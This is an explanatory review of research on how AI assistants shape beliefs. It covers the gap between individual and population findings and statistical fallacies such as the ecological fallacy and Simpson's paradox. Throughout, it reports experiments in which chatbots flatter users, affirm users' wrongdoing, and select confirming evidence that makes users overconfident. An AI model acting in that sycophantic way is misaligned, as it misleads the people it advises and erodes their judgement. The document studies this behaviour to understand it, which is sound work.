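# How AI assistants change beliefs: reconciling individual and population evidence

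## The apparent conflict between individual and population findings

AI assistants, or chatbots, are conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026), and people consult assistants about money, health, legal trouble and their private lives. Researchers study how these conversations affect beliefs in two ways. Some track how individuals change over a conversation, while others examine whether views within a group or population end up closer together or further apart. The two kinds of findings often seem to contradict each other.

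Imagine a user, Clara, who leans towards thinking that her city should cap rents. When she asks her AI assistant about it, the assistant praises her reasoning and gives her three arguments for a cap and one against. She ends the chat slightly more in favour of a cap and much more certain of her view. Suppose the assistant does the same for everyone else in the city, supporting opponents of the cap in their own view. We would expect opinions to move further apart, but a survey some months later finds them closer together than before, so the individual and population findings seem to contradict each other.

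Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became more convinced that they were in the right. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people's political attitudes were more extreme and more certain after brief chats with agreeable chatbots. By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice slanted towards the user still drew opposite-leaning participants closer together. In John Burn-Murdoch's simulation for the Financial Times, which UnHerd has criticised, chatbots nudged simulated users away from extreme positions.

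The population findings also conflict with each other. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) found that liberal and conservative commenters on Reddit moved apart after ChatGPT's release.

### What there is to measure

Much of the trouble comes from words like "polarized" and "extreme", which cover several quantities at once. It helps to separate them.

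A person's position is where she stands on a question, measured on a scale such as one from 0 (firm opposition to any rent cap) to 100 (full support). Extremity is the distance of that position from the middle of the scale, so people at 30 and 70 are equally extreme. Certainty is how sure a person is of her position, and it must be measured with a separate question. Rathje and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with gun control and their certainty separately, before and after the chat, as Hedrih describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026).

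Two further measures apply only to populations. The first is spread, or how widely positions vary. The usual measure is the standard deviation (SD), which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average position. The second is the change in the gap between people who began on opposite sides, called convergence when the gap narrows and divergence when it widens. Affective polarization is hostility between political camps, as distinct from the distance between their positions. Wang and colleagues report that on Reddit the distance grew while the hostility fell.

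Sycophancy, finally, is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or selectively support its user. It is a property of the assistant's answers, so researchers can measure it from transcripts without knowing what users came to believe. A high sycophancy score alone is therefore not evidence that anyone changed their position.

Here is a city of four people, with invented numbers. Certainty runs from 0 to 10.

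| Person | Position, before and after | Extremity, before and after | Certainty, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, then 20 | 40, then 30 | 7, then 8 |
| Ben | 40, then 35 | 10, then 15 | 4, then 6 |
| Clara | 60, then 65 | 10, then 15 | 5, then 8 |
| Dev | 90, then 80 | 40, then 30 | 8, then 9 |

Clara and Ben each moved further in the direction they already leaned, and the gap between them grew from 20 points to 30. Ana and Dev, who began near the ends of the scale, moved a greater distance towards the middle. The SD of the four positions fell from 29.2 to 23.7, and the gap between the average opponent and the average supporter fell from 50 to 45. All four people became more certain, including the two who moderated. So a researcher could correctly report rising extremity after interviewing Clara and Ben, convergence after surveying the whole city, or overconfidence on all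 sides after asking only about certainty. The table does not include hostility, which could have risen or fallen.

### Reasoning from groups to individuals

Social scientists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In the first half of the twentieth century, they often had statistics for districts or states but not for the people living there, so they correlated those figures and drew conclusions about individuals. Inferring what happens to individuals from a pattern among groups or in a total is called the ecological fallacy.

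The classic demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 United States census to measure the correlation between birthplace and illiteracy among people aged ten and over. Among individuals, the correlation was .118 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive value means that the foreign-born were more often illiterate. About 10 per cent of the foreign-born could not read and write, compared with 3 per cent of the native-born. Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born residents in each state with the percentage of illiterates there and got −.526, which means that states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were more often illiterate. Across the census's nine large regions, the correlation was −.619.

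Both results are correct. Immigrants had settled mostly in states where nearly all native-born people could read. In a hypothetical state with 20 per cent immigrants, if 8 per cent of immigrants and 1 per cent of natives are illiterate, the overall rate is 2.4 per cent. In another with 2 per cent immigrants, if the figures are 12 and 8 per cent, the overall rate is about 8 per cent. Immigrants are more likely to be illiterate than natives in each state, but the state with more immigrants has the lower overall rate.

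Robinson also gave the exact relation between the levels. Rearranged, it reads:

r = c₁c₂ · r(between) + √(1 − c₁²) · √(1 − c₂²) · r(within)

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r(between) is the correlation among the area percentages, and r(within) is the average correlation among individuals inside each area. The terms c₁ and c₂, which run from 0 to 1, measure how strongly each of the two characteristics clusters by area. If they are .3 and .2, which is fairly weak clustering, r(between) has a weight of only .06 and r(within) has a weight of about .93. A between-state correlation of −.5 then lowers the individual correlation by only .03, and one of +.5 raises it by the same amount, so a strong correlation among states can be a poor guide to the correlation among individuals.

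An inference from groups to individuals can be wrong even when both correlations have the same sign. In Robinson's other example, the correlation between race and illiteracy was .203 among individuals, .773 among states and .946 among the nine regions. Anyone who took the regional figure as the individual correlation would have overstated the link more than fourfold.

Even if opinion is more moderate in regions where more people use chatbots, chatbots may not be making their users more moderate. The regions might also differ in education, age or local politics, and the users in each region might be the least moderate people there.

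### Reasoning from individuals to groups

Many readers went too far, according to the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, when they took Robinson to have shown that only data on individuals can be trusted. Harvard Medical School quotes Firebaugh in its account of a later reanalysis of the same census data by S. V. Subramanian and co-authors. They found no errors in Robinson's calculations, but they did find that states with legal segregation had higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents. Correlations among individuals do not reveal this influence of place.

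Firebaugh's example is the 1968 presidential election. Black voters were less likely than others to vote for the segregationist George Wallace, but he did better in the regions with the most Black residents. Someone who knew only the first fact would have expected him to do worst in those regions. White voters there must have been more likely to support him than white voters elsewhere.

The expectation about Wallace is a case of the atomistic fallacy, which is inferring what happens to a population from a pattern among individuals. It is the reverse of the ecological fallacy. In research on assistants it is probably the easier of the two to commit, because the best experiments randomize individual people, and it is easy to go from "users became more extreme" to "society is polarizing". But suppose that four people who all favour a rent cap stand at 55, 65, 75 and 85, and that after some weeks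 with an assistant they stand at 80, 82, 86 and 90. Every one of them is more extreme, but their SD has dropped from 11.2 to 3.8 because they have bunched together at one end.

Rare but serious cases can lead to the same mistake. *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, presented an article on "AI psychosis", which is what some writers call delusions that chatbots appear to feed, as a sign pointing the other way from the Financial Times's March 2026 article. The two articles are compatible. If one person in ten thousand moves from 60 to 100 in a population with an average position of 50 and an SD of 25, the SD rises by about 0.005 points, which no survey could detect. Such cases still matter to the people involved and may be the best reason to worry about sycophancy, but they aren't evidence about the spread of opinion.

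A researcher who uses only individual-level data can make a related mistake. In Simpson's paradox, an association appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the original example, in which 50 per cent of patients recovered with or without treatment. Among men, about 61 per cent recovered with treatment and 57 per cent without. Among women, the rates were 44 and 40 per cent. Treated patients did better in both groups, but most of them were women, who recovered less often than men with or without treatment.

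Surveys that compare people who use assistants with people who do not can show the same reversal, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Random assignment in a large enough sample prevents this by making the mix of subgroups about equal across conditions. However, the result may not hold in a population with a different mix.

Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013) that the paradox is most likely when people draw inferences across levels, such as from differences between people to changes within one person. For example, people who work faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one of them who speeds up will make more mistakes. Similarly, a finding that heavy users of assistants hold milder views than light users does not show how heavier use would change any one user's views.

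### Five questions for a pair of findings

Individual and population findings are still linked. If the same people answer the same question twice, the change in their average position equals the average of their individual changes, and the change in spread depends on where each person started and how far they moved. Two accurate findings about the same people, measure, comparison and period cannot conflict. When two findings seem to, they usually differ in one of these respects, or in the arithmetic, and checking them in that order saves time.

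1. What did the researchers measure? If one study reports surer users and another a narrower gap between camps, there is nothing to reconcile yet. Both could be true of the same four people, as in the table.

2. What did they compare it with? An assistant can leave users surer than a critical assistant would and still leave them no surer than if they had talked to nobody. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with non-sycophantic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann also had a no-chat control, meaning a comparison in which participants answer the same questions without talking to an assistant. The effect of sycophancy and the effect of using an assistant at all are different quantities, and they can have opposite signs.

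3. In whom? Paid participants in an online experiment, people who comment on a political forum and simulated users, who are themselves language models, are three very different populations. Where the people in a study began also matters, since someone already at 95 has little room to become more extreme.

4. Over what time? The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lasted at most four minutes. Wang and colleagues compared the three months before ChatGPT's release with the three months after. A short chat can show an immediate reaction and cannot show whether it lasts, while over months other events move opinion too, and people join or leave the forum.

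5. How did they add up the individual shifts? They may have averaged the shifts, averaged the changes in extremity, compared the two sides or calculated the SD, and on a forum they may have counted every comment or every author once. The choice can decide the headline. In the four-person city the shifts are +10, −5, +5 and −10. Their average is zero, although nobody stood still and the spread fell by almost a fifth.

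## How to read experiments on validating chatbots

Suppose Clara rates her certainty about the rent cap at 8 out of 10 after her chat. To measure the chat's effect, we need to know how certain she would have been otherwise, which depends on what she would have done instead. She could have talked to an assistant that criticized her reasoning, to a default assistant (one as users normally meet it, without instructions to be more or less agreeable), to an assistant about another subject, or to nobody. Suppose people like her end up at 8 after a validating chat, 7.5 after a default chat, 7 after no chat and 5 after a critical chat. Validation then raises certainty by 3 points compared with criticism, but by only 1 point compared with no chat. A default chat raises it by half a point compared with no chat.

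Comparing a validating chatbot with a critical one helps a developer decide how agreeable to make an assistant that people will use anyway. To measure how the arrival of assistants changes beliefs, an experiment has to compare using an assistant with using none. Readers can easily mistake the first kind of result for the second.

### A validating reply against a critical one

Cheng and colleagues first tested the assistants themselves. They collected replies from 11 models, excluded those that took no clear side, and counted how many of the rest affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and others vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models affirmed the writer 51 per cent of the time. For 6,560 statements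 about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the rate was 47 per cent. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher".

The headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the three figures of 48, 51 and 47 average just under 49. If so, the models affirmed about 87 per cent of the people who asked for advice, compared with 39 per cent for humans. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a model as 49 per cent "more likely" than a human to affirm, which sounds like a ratio. A ratio of that size would put the models' rate on the requests for advice at only about 58 per cent. It also can't be calculated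 for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues picked posts where humans had not affirmed the user.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to find out what users came to believe. In the first two (804 and 801 people), participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where they were in the wrong according to Reddit users but not according to GPT-4o. They then read a reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a validating or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

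In the three experiments, people who received validation rated themselves more in the right by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points, and less willing to repair the relationship by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrel than about one they have just read about. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a human significantly changed either rating. In messages to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received validation.

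The third experiment doesn't show how much of the 1.04-point gap validation caused, because we don't know how people would have rated themselves without a chat. The gap was an increase of 25 per cent, so the critical group must have averaged about 4.2 and the validated group about 5.2. Validation caused the whole gap if people would have rated themselves 4.2 without a chat, and none of it if they would have said 5.2, in which case the critical chatbot lowered their ratings. If they would have given a rating in between, both chatbots contributed. This is a guess, but most people who retell a quarrel probably start out thinking they were mostly right, which would mean criticism caused a good share of the gap.

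Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, which they say is hard to build because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. A group that chatted with nobody would have avoided this problem. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise note in a footnote that the design does not identify the effect of using AI compared with deciding without it.

The comparison is still informative, because the validating chatbot in the third experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do. The 1.04-point difference is therefore roughly the effect of using a typically agreeable assistant rather than a much more critical one. This is good evidence that people would be more willing to apologise if their assistants challenged them more, but no evidence that people who consult an assistant are less willing to apologise than people who consult nobody.

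Two design choices also limit how far the effect sizes generalize. In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues explain that they asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly so that beliefs would have room to change. They also heard from only one person in each conflict. If both people had consulted a validating assistant, each might have become more certain that the other was to blame, but an experiment with only one of them cannot measure the gap between their views.

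The experiments also ended after a single reply or conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week study among its five and reports that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. The longer study addresses a related worry, but it doesn't test whether people's opinions drift apart.

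### Adding a neutral chat and a default assistant

The political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* come closer to separating the two comparisons. In the first, as Hedrih describes it, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with one of four GPT-4o chatbots. The researchers told one chatbot to validate the participant's view of gun control and another to question it, and they gave a third no instructions. The fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment (1,019 people) repeated the design with GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

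*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that validation raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. If the control is also the baseline for the first figure, the gap in extremity between the validating and disagreeable chatbots is 4.96 points, nearly twice the effect of validation alone. Without the cats-and-dogs control, Rathje and colleagues could have reported only this gap, not how much of it came from disagreement.

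The result for the default chatbot should be considered separately. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, chatting with unmodified GPT-4o did not significantly increase the extremity of participants' views. Conlon and Schwardmann accordingly read the paper as finding "no effect of standard models". This is the paper's most relevant result for ordinary use, since few people instruct an assistant to agree with them, but it is also easy to overinterpret.

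First, an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. Each group in the first experiment had about 270 people. If changes in extremity had an SD of 15 points (an assumed figure), the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about ±2.5 points. A true rise of 1 point would then usually not be statistically significant, but it might matter if it recurred over many conversations.

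Average extremity can also stay the same while everybody moves. If a default chatbot shifts all users 5 points towards gun control, supporters become 5 points more extreme and opponents 5 points less extreme. With equal numbers on each side, the average change in extremity is zero, even though the group's opinion has shifted and the gap between the sides is unchanged. A chatbot that pulled both sides towards the middle would lower average extremity, so finding no change in average extremity is some evidence against strong moderation as well as strong radicalisation.

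Iyer infers from the flat result that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot. That doesn't follow, because only the transcripts would show whether the model flattered people.

The third experiment (1,183 people; GPT-5, Claude and Gemini) dropped the default chatbot and tested two versions each of the validating and disagreeable chatbots, one that supplied facts and one that only validated or disagreed. The validating chatbots left people more extreme than the disagreeable ones did, but only when both supplied facts. Praise made the chats more enjoyable, but positions moved mainly because of the choice of facts. This is a little surprising, because complaints about sycophancy are usually about praise. An assistant could therefore be polite, accurate and free of flattery and still push people further in the direction they already lean by leaving out facts.

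### How selected evidence makes people surer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how selected evidence could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their imagined user follows Bayes' rule. She starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols:

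p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what she already knew and d₁ is the new evidence. As long as the evidence comes from the world, she will get closer to the truth. But suppose she tells an assistant her current guess, h*, and it picks an example that would be typical if h* were true. She doesn't know the example was chosen this way, so she updates as if it were a fair sample.

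Suppose a thousand people each think it 60 per cent likely that rent caps reduce evictions. Suppose also that evictions would have fallen in 80 per cent of capped cities if caps work, and in 20 per cent if they don't. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, so 600 tell the assistant that caps work and 400 say they don't. The assistant then tells each person about one city, chosen as though that person's guess were right.

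Someone who guessed that caps work has an 80 per cent chance of hearing about a city where evictions fell, which raises her confidence that caps work from 60 to 86 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of hearing about a city where they didn't, which lowers it to 27 per cent. On average, the 600 people who guessed that caps work end up at 74 per cent, and the 400 who guessed that they don't end up at 39 per cent. The average for all thousand is 0.6 × 74 + 0.4 × 39, which is still 60 per cent.

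Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. Across the whole population, the assistant gives examples in exactly the mix that people with those beliefs already expected, so the average belief stays the same, whatever the truth is. Individual beliefs do change. If one of the 600 sticks to her guess and hears about five cities, four favourable and one not, she will be 99 per cent sure that caps work. After many more examples, about 600 people are nearly certain that caps work, 400 are nearly certain that they don't, and the average is still 60 per cent. A survey that reported only the average would show no change, even though the city had split into two camps. If the assistant had drawn its cities fairly and caps did nothing, all thousand people's confidence that caps work would have moved towards zero.

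The argument holds only if the user takes the examples at face value, though she need not be vain or engage in wishful thinking. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect some slant in the examples correct for it.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's number game. Players saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which here was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right, and saw another sequence from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two", so a chatbot that answers with 8-10-12 confirms the guess without bringing them closer to the true rule.

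| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sequences that break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth condition, the chatbot praised players enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8 per cent of players found the rule.

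People whose guesses were only ever confirmed became more confident, though most of them were wrong. Confidence fell in the random condition. More people dropped out of that condition before giving a final rating (16.1 per cent, against 1.8 per cent with confirming sequences), but even if all the dropouts had kept their confidence unchanged, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

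The discovery results are less consistent. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming sequences was not statistically significant. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one, but they counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is larger than the 8.2-point difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots, which they treat as real.

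Random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to contradict the player's guess, perhaps partly because the contradicting sequences still depended on that guess. Batista and Griffiths give the example of answering the guess "increases by two" with 2-8-14. This rules out the guess, but the numbers still rise in equal steps, so the player could move on to another guess that is too narrow. An assistant that reliably disagrees with you is therefore a poor substitute for a neutral one, since its examples also depend on what you said and aren't a fair sample of the world.

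No group played without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show that GPT-5.1 made people worse at finding the rule than they would have been alone. The 5.4-point rise in confidence is measured from before the game to after it, and three rounds of any game might make people a little surer. The game also differed from ordinary use because the default chatbot acted as a sort of quizmaster, whereas someone using an assistant at home could just ask it for the rule. The experiment had no opposing camps, so only the theory bears on whether a population splits.

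### Ways of disagreeing

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested whether disagreement, the opposite of validation, makes people less extreme. It reports two experiments with 1,035 US adults. The first had 508 Democrats and Republicans, and the second had 527 people whose age, sex and ethnicity roughly matched the country's. Participants gave their positions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. A chatbot built on GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme position.

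It did so in one of three ways. The blunt version was firm and avoided conceding anything. The receptive version hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's view. The third version did this too, and also acted like a good listener, mainly by asking questions. The second experiment left out the version that was only receptive. A control group talked with a chatbot about firefighters.

In the pooled data from both experiments, the listening chatbot reduced extremity by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the control, and the blunt one reduced it by 0.28. The chatbot's manner therefore made no detectable difference to how extreme people's positions were. In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly in extremity, so the pooled result depends on the second.

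The control group is also needed to account for regression to the mean. When researchers select each person's most extreme answer and ask the question again, the second answer tends to be milder even if nothing happened in between, because the first was extreme partly by chance. In the second experiment, extremity fell by an average of 0.63 points across all groups, on a scale from 0 to 5. The pooled effect of counterarguing was about 0.3 points, so a good part of the fall must have occurred among people in the control group, who had talked only about firefighters. In a simple before-and-after study, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

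On the original 11-point scale, 0.3 points is about 3 per cent of the range. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots lowered extremity by 2.28 percentage points compared with a chat about pets. If those are hundredths of the attitude scale, the two teams found effects of about the same size with different topics and models, which is reassuring. But both teams had to tell their chatbots to disagree, so neither result shows what an assistant does without that instruction.

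The chatbot's manner did affect hostility. Hruschka and Appel asked participants how warmly they felt, from 0 to 100, towards a person who disagreed with them on the issue. The listening chatbot raised warmth by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control, a chat about firefighters, and by 0.55 compared with the blunt chatbot. The blunt chatbot therefore left people colder towards their opponents than the control did, even though it moved their positions closer to the middle. One could cite the same conversations as evidence that chatbots reduce polarization, measured by positions, or increase it, measured by warmth.

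Participants were also much more willing to use the listening chatbot again than the blunt one, a difference of 1.35 standard deviations. This could matter a good deal outside the laboratory, because Rathje and colleagues found that people chose validating chatbots over disagreeable ones and considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. An assistant that moderates its users' views has little effect on a population if people stop using it. Neither team tested whether people would choose a chatbot that listens well but disagrees with them over one that simply agrees.

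### The four sets of experiments side by side

The default chatbot of Rathje and colleagues has its own row because its result differs from that of the validating one.

| Experiments | Compared with | Outcome | Result | What they cannot show about ordinary use or a population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, validating chatbot | A critical reply or chatbot | Feeling in the right; willingness to repair a quarrel | Up 1.04 to 2.04 points and down 0.49 to 1.45 points on 7-point scales | Whether people end up surer than with no assistant; whether the two parties to a quarrel move apart |
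| Rathje and colleagues, validating chatbot | A chat about pets; a disagreeable chatbot | Extremity and certainty on political issues | Extremity up 2.68 points, certainty up 4.04 | What happens when nobody tells the assistant to agree; whether effects last |
| Rathje and colleagues, default chatbot | A chat about pets | Extremity | No significant rise | Whether the true effect is zero or merely small; whether the two sides moved closer together |
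| Batista and Griffiths, confirming and default chatbots | Disconfirming or random sequences | Finding a rule; confidence in a guess | Confidence up 9.5 and 5.4 points; most players failed to find the rule | How people do without a chatbot, or when they can ask questions; whether opposing camps form |
| Hruschka and Appel, disagreeing chatbots | A chat about firefighters | Extremity; warmth towards opponents | Extremity down by 0.27 to 0.28 SD; warmth up or down depending on manner | What a default assistant does; whether people would choose to use a chatbot that disagrees |

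## How a validating assistant can bring choices together

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether a default assistant moves people who lean in opposite directions closer together or further apart than they would be with no assistant. None of the experiments above measured this. Their study covered 1,510 adults in the United States and 30 kinds of decision. The assistant mostly supported whatever the user was inclined to do, yet people with opposite leanings ended up making more similar choices.

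The decisions came from a set that the economist Benjamin Enke and co-authors assembled for an earlier study, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. Some have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depend on taste or values, such as how much to pay for coffee or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Each participant faced ten of the 30 decisions, in random order.

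### One decision from start to finish

The dictator game is a standard experiment on generosity. In this version, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The stranger gets double what she sends, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the money disappears.

After two comprehension questions, the participant said whether she was leaning towards "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". She was then randomly assigned to a condition. In the no-chat control, she went straight to her decision. In the baseline condition, she first talked to a chatbot instructed to be friendly and brief. In the more sycophantic condition, the chatbot had one additional instruction, to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons. About half the chats used GPT-4o and the rest used GPT-5.2.

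Each chat opened with a ready-made message that described the game and gave her leaning. Only about 14 per cent of participants edited this message, so the chatbot nearly always had the information it needed to give a pleasing answer. After chatting for two and a half to four minutes, she chose an amount from $0 to $3. At the end of the study, the researchers picked one of her ten decisions at random, and in most tasks that decision affected how much real money she or someone else received.

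She also said how certain she was that her best choice lay within 10 cents of the amount she had picked, and how certain she was that the right amount lay on her side of $1.50. The two questions gave different results, even though they sound alike.

Every participant did three or four tasks in each of the three conditions. Together they made 5,061 decisions without a chat, 5,030 after a baseline chat and 5,009 after a more sycophantic one.

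### How to measure the gap

For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann called one direction "up" (sending a substantial amount, say) and the other "down". They then estimated this equation, once for each type of chat:

Choice = α + β₀ · LeanUp + β₁ · T · LeanUp + β₂ · T · LeanDown + ε

LeanUp is 1 for people who leaned up and 0 for everyone else, and LeanDown is the reverse. T is 1 after a chat and 0 without one, and ε covers everything else that affects a choice. So α is the average choice of people who leaned down and had no chat, and β₀ is how much more the people who leaned up chose without a chat. The chat changes the average choice of those who leaned up by β₁ and of those who leaned down by β₂. The change in the gap between the two groups is therefore:

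ΔDivergence = β₁ − β₂

A negative ΔDivergence means the two groups converge. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards sending little send $0.80 on average and people who lean towards sending a lot send $1.80. After a chat, they send $0.90 and $1.70. Then β₀ is $1.00, β₁ is −$0.10, β₂ is +$0.10, and the gap has shrunk by $0.20. If both groups shift by the same amount in the same direction, ΔDivergence is zero. The measure does not capture how much people vary within each group.

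To combine choices measured in dollars, hours and percentages, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices made in the same task without a chat. All results below are in these units.

### Slanted advice and a smaller gap

The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 considerations that favour one choice or the other, and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones the chatbot raised in about 10,000 chats. Human assistants who checked a sample agreed with these marks 79 per cent of the time, and with each other 73 per cent of the time. On average, 61.9 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. The chatbot also tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks.

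Without a chat, the two groups were 1.028 SD apart. After a baseline chat, people who had leaned up chose 0.113 SD lower and people who had leaned down chose 0.103 SD higher. The gap therefore shrank by 0.216 SD (with a margin of error of about 0.07), or about a fifth.

One transcript shows how support and moderation can go together. A participant had $1,000 to split between a savings account and a stock fund, and leaned towards savings. The chatbot said this made sense and asked how a 15 per cent fall in the fund would feel. When the participant said it would be upsetting, the chatbot called savings a good match, but suggested an 80 to 20 split because a small amount in the fund would still offer some growth. The participant put $200 in the fund. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chatbot 8 out of 9 for agreement. We can't know what this person would have done alone, but someone who leans towards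 savings might easily have put nothing in the fund.

The more sycophantic chatbot shrank the gap by only 0.033 SD, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the considerations it gave, 77.3 per cent were supporting. The extra sycophancy removed about 85 per cent of the convergence. Choices did not diverge, although the margin of error allows for a gap up to about 0.04 SD wider than with no chat. When instructed to be more sycophantic, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.118 SD, while GPT-5.2 widened it by an estimated 0.054 SD, which could be due to chance.

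| Change compared with no chat, in SD | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people who leaned up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Choices of people who leaned down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Gap in certainty about which direction is right | −0.072 | +0.120 |
| Certainty about one's own choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.155 | +0.170 |
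| Certainty about one's own choice, other tasks | +0.127 | +0.196 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.122 | −0.097 |

The 0.216 figure is probably a little too large, because three of the tasks offer only two options. Suppose 90 per cent of people who lean towards cooperating in a game do cooperate, and 10 per cent of those who lean against it do. If a chatbot confuses one person in ten into choosing by coin flip, these figures become 86 and 14 per cent. The gap falls from 80 to 72 points even though nobody has learned anything. When the researchers replaced the choices in these three tasks with ratings of how certain people were that the "up" option was better, the gap started at 0.874 SD and shrank by 0.141 SD, about a sixth.

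The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 individual tasks. At the 10 per cent significance level, ten tasks showed convergence and one, the price of coffee, showed divergence. If chats had no effect in any task, we would expect about three significant results by chance, split between the two directions, so one divergence is no more than expected but ten convergences are far more.

The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, said that advice "depolarizes" choices. The October revision uses "converge", which is safer because the experiment did not measure hostility between camps.

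### What experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7 per cent) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. When asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect choices, 82.3 per cent predicted divergence, and only 10.0 per cent predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers, as did senior and junior researchers.

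The researchers acknowledge that asking about sycophancy just before divergence may have pushed some survey answers towards divergence. Even so, it is hard to argue that they chose tasks in which everybody already expected advice to be harmless.

Most of the experts who predicted convergence seem to have done so for the wrong reason. About three quarters of them thought sycophancy would backfire, for example because obvious flattery would make people suspicious and lead them to reconsider. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence than the baseline one, but it produced less. Only 2.4 per cent of all respondents predicted both that the baseline chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would push them apart.

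### Surer of the choice, less sure of the leaning

People became more certain of their decisions even as those decisions became more alike. After a baseline chat, certainty rose by 0.155 SD in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.127 SD in tasks without one. A researcher who measured only certainty might have concluded that the chatbot was entrenching people in their views.

The other certainty question shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose a participant in the dictator game would have sent 40 cents without a chat but sends $1.20 after one. She may be surer that $1.20 is about right for her than she would have been about 40 cents. But she is probably less sure that the best amount is below $1.50, because her choice is now close to $1.50. In the baseline condition, the gap between the two groups in certainty about the right direction shrank by 0.072 SD. This effect is weak, and it is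 no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between people and tasks.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the same gap grew by 0.120 SD, and this result holds after the adjustment. So extra validation drove people apart by making them more certain that their original leaning was right, though their choices stayed about where they would have been without a chat. This is closer to the results of Rathje and colleagues, whose validating chatbots raised certainty more than extremity.

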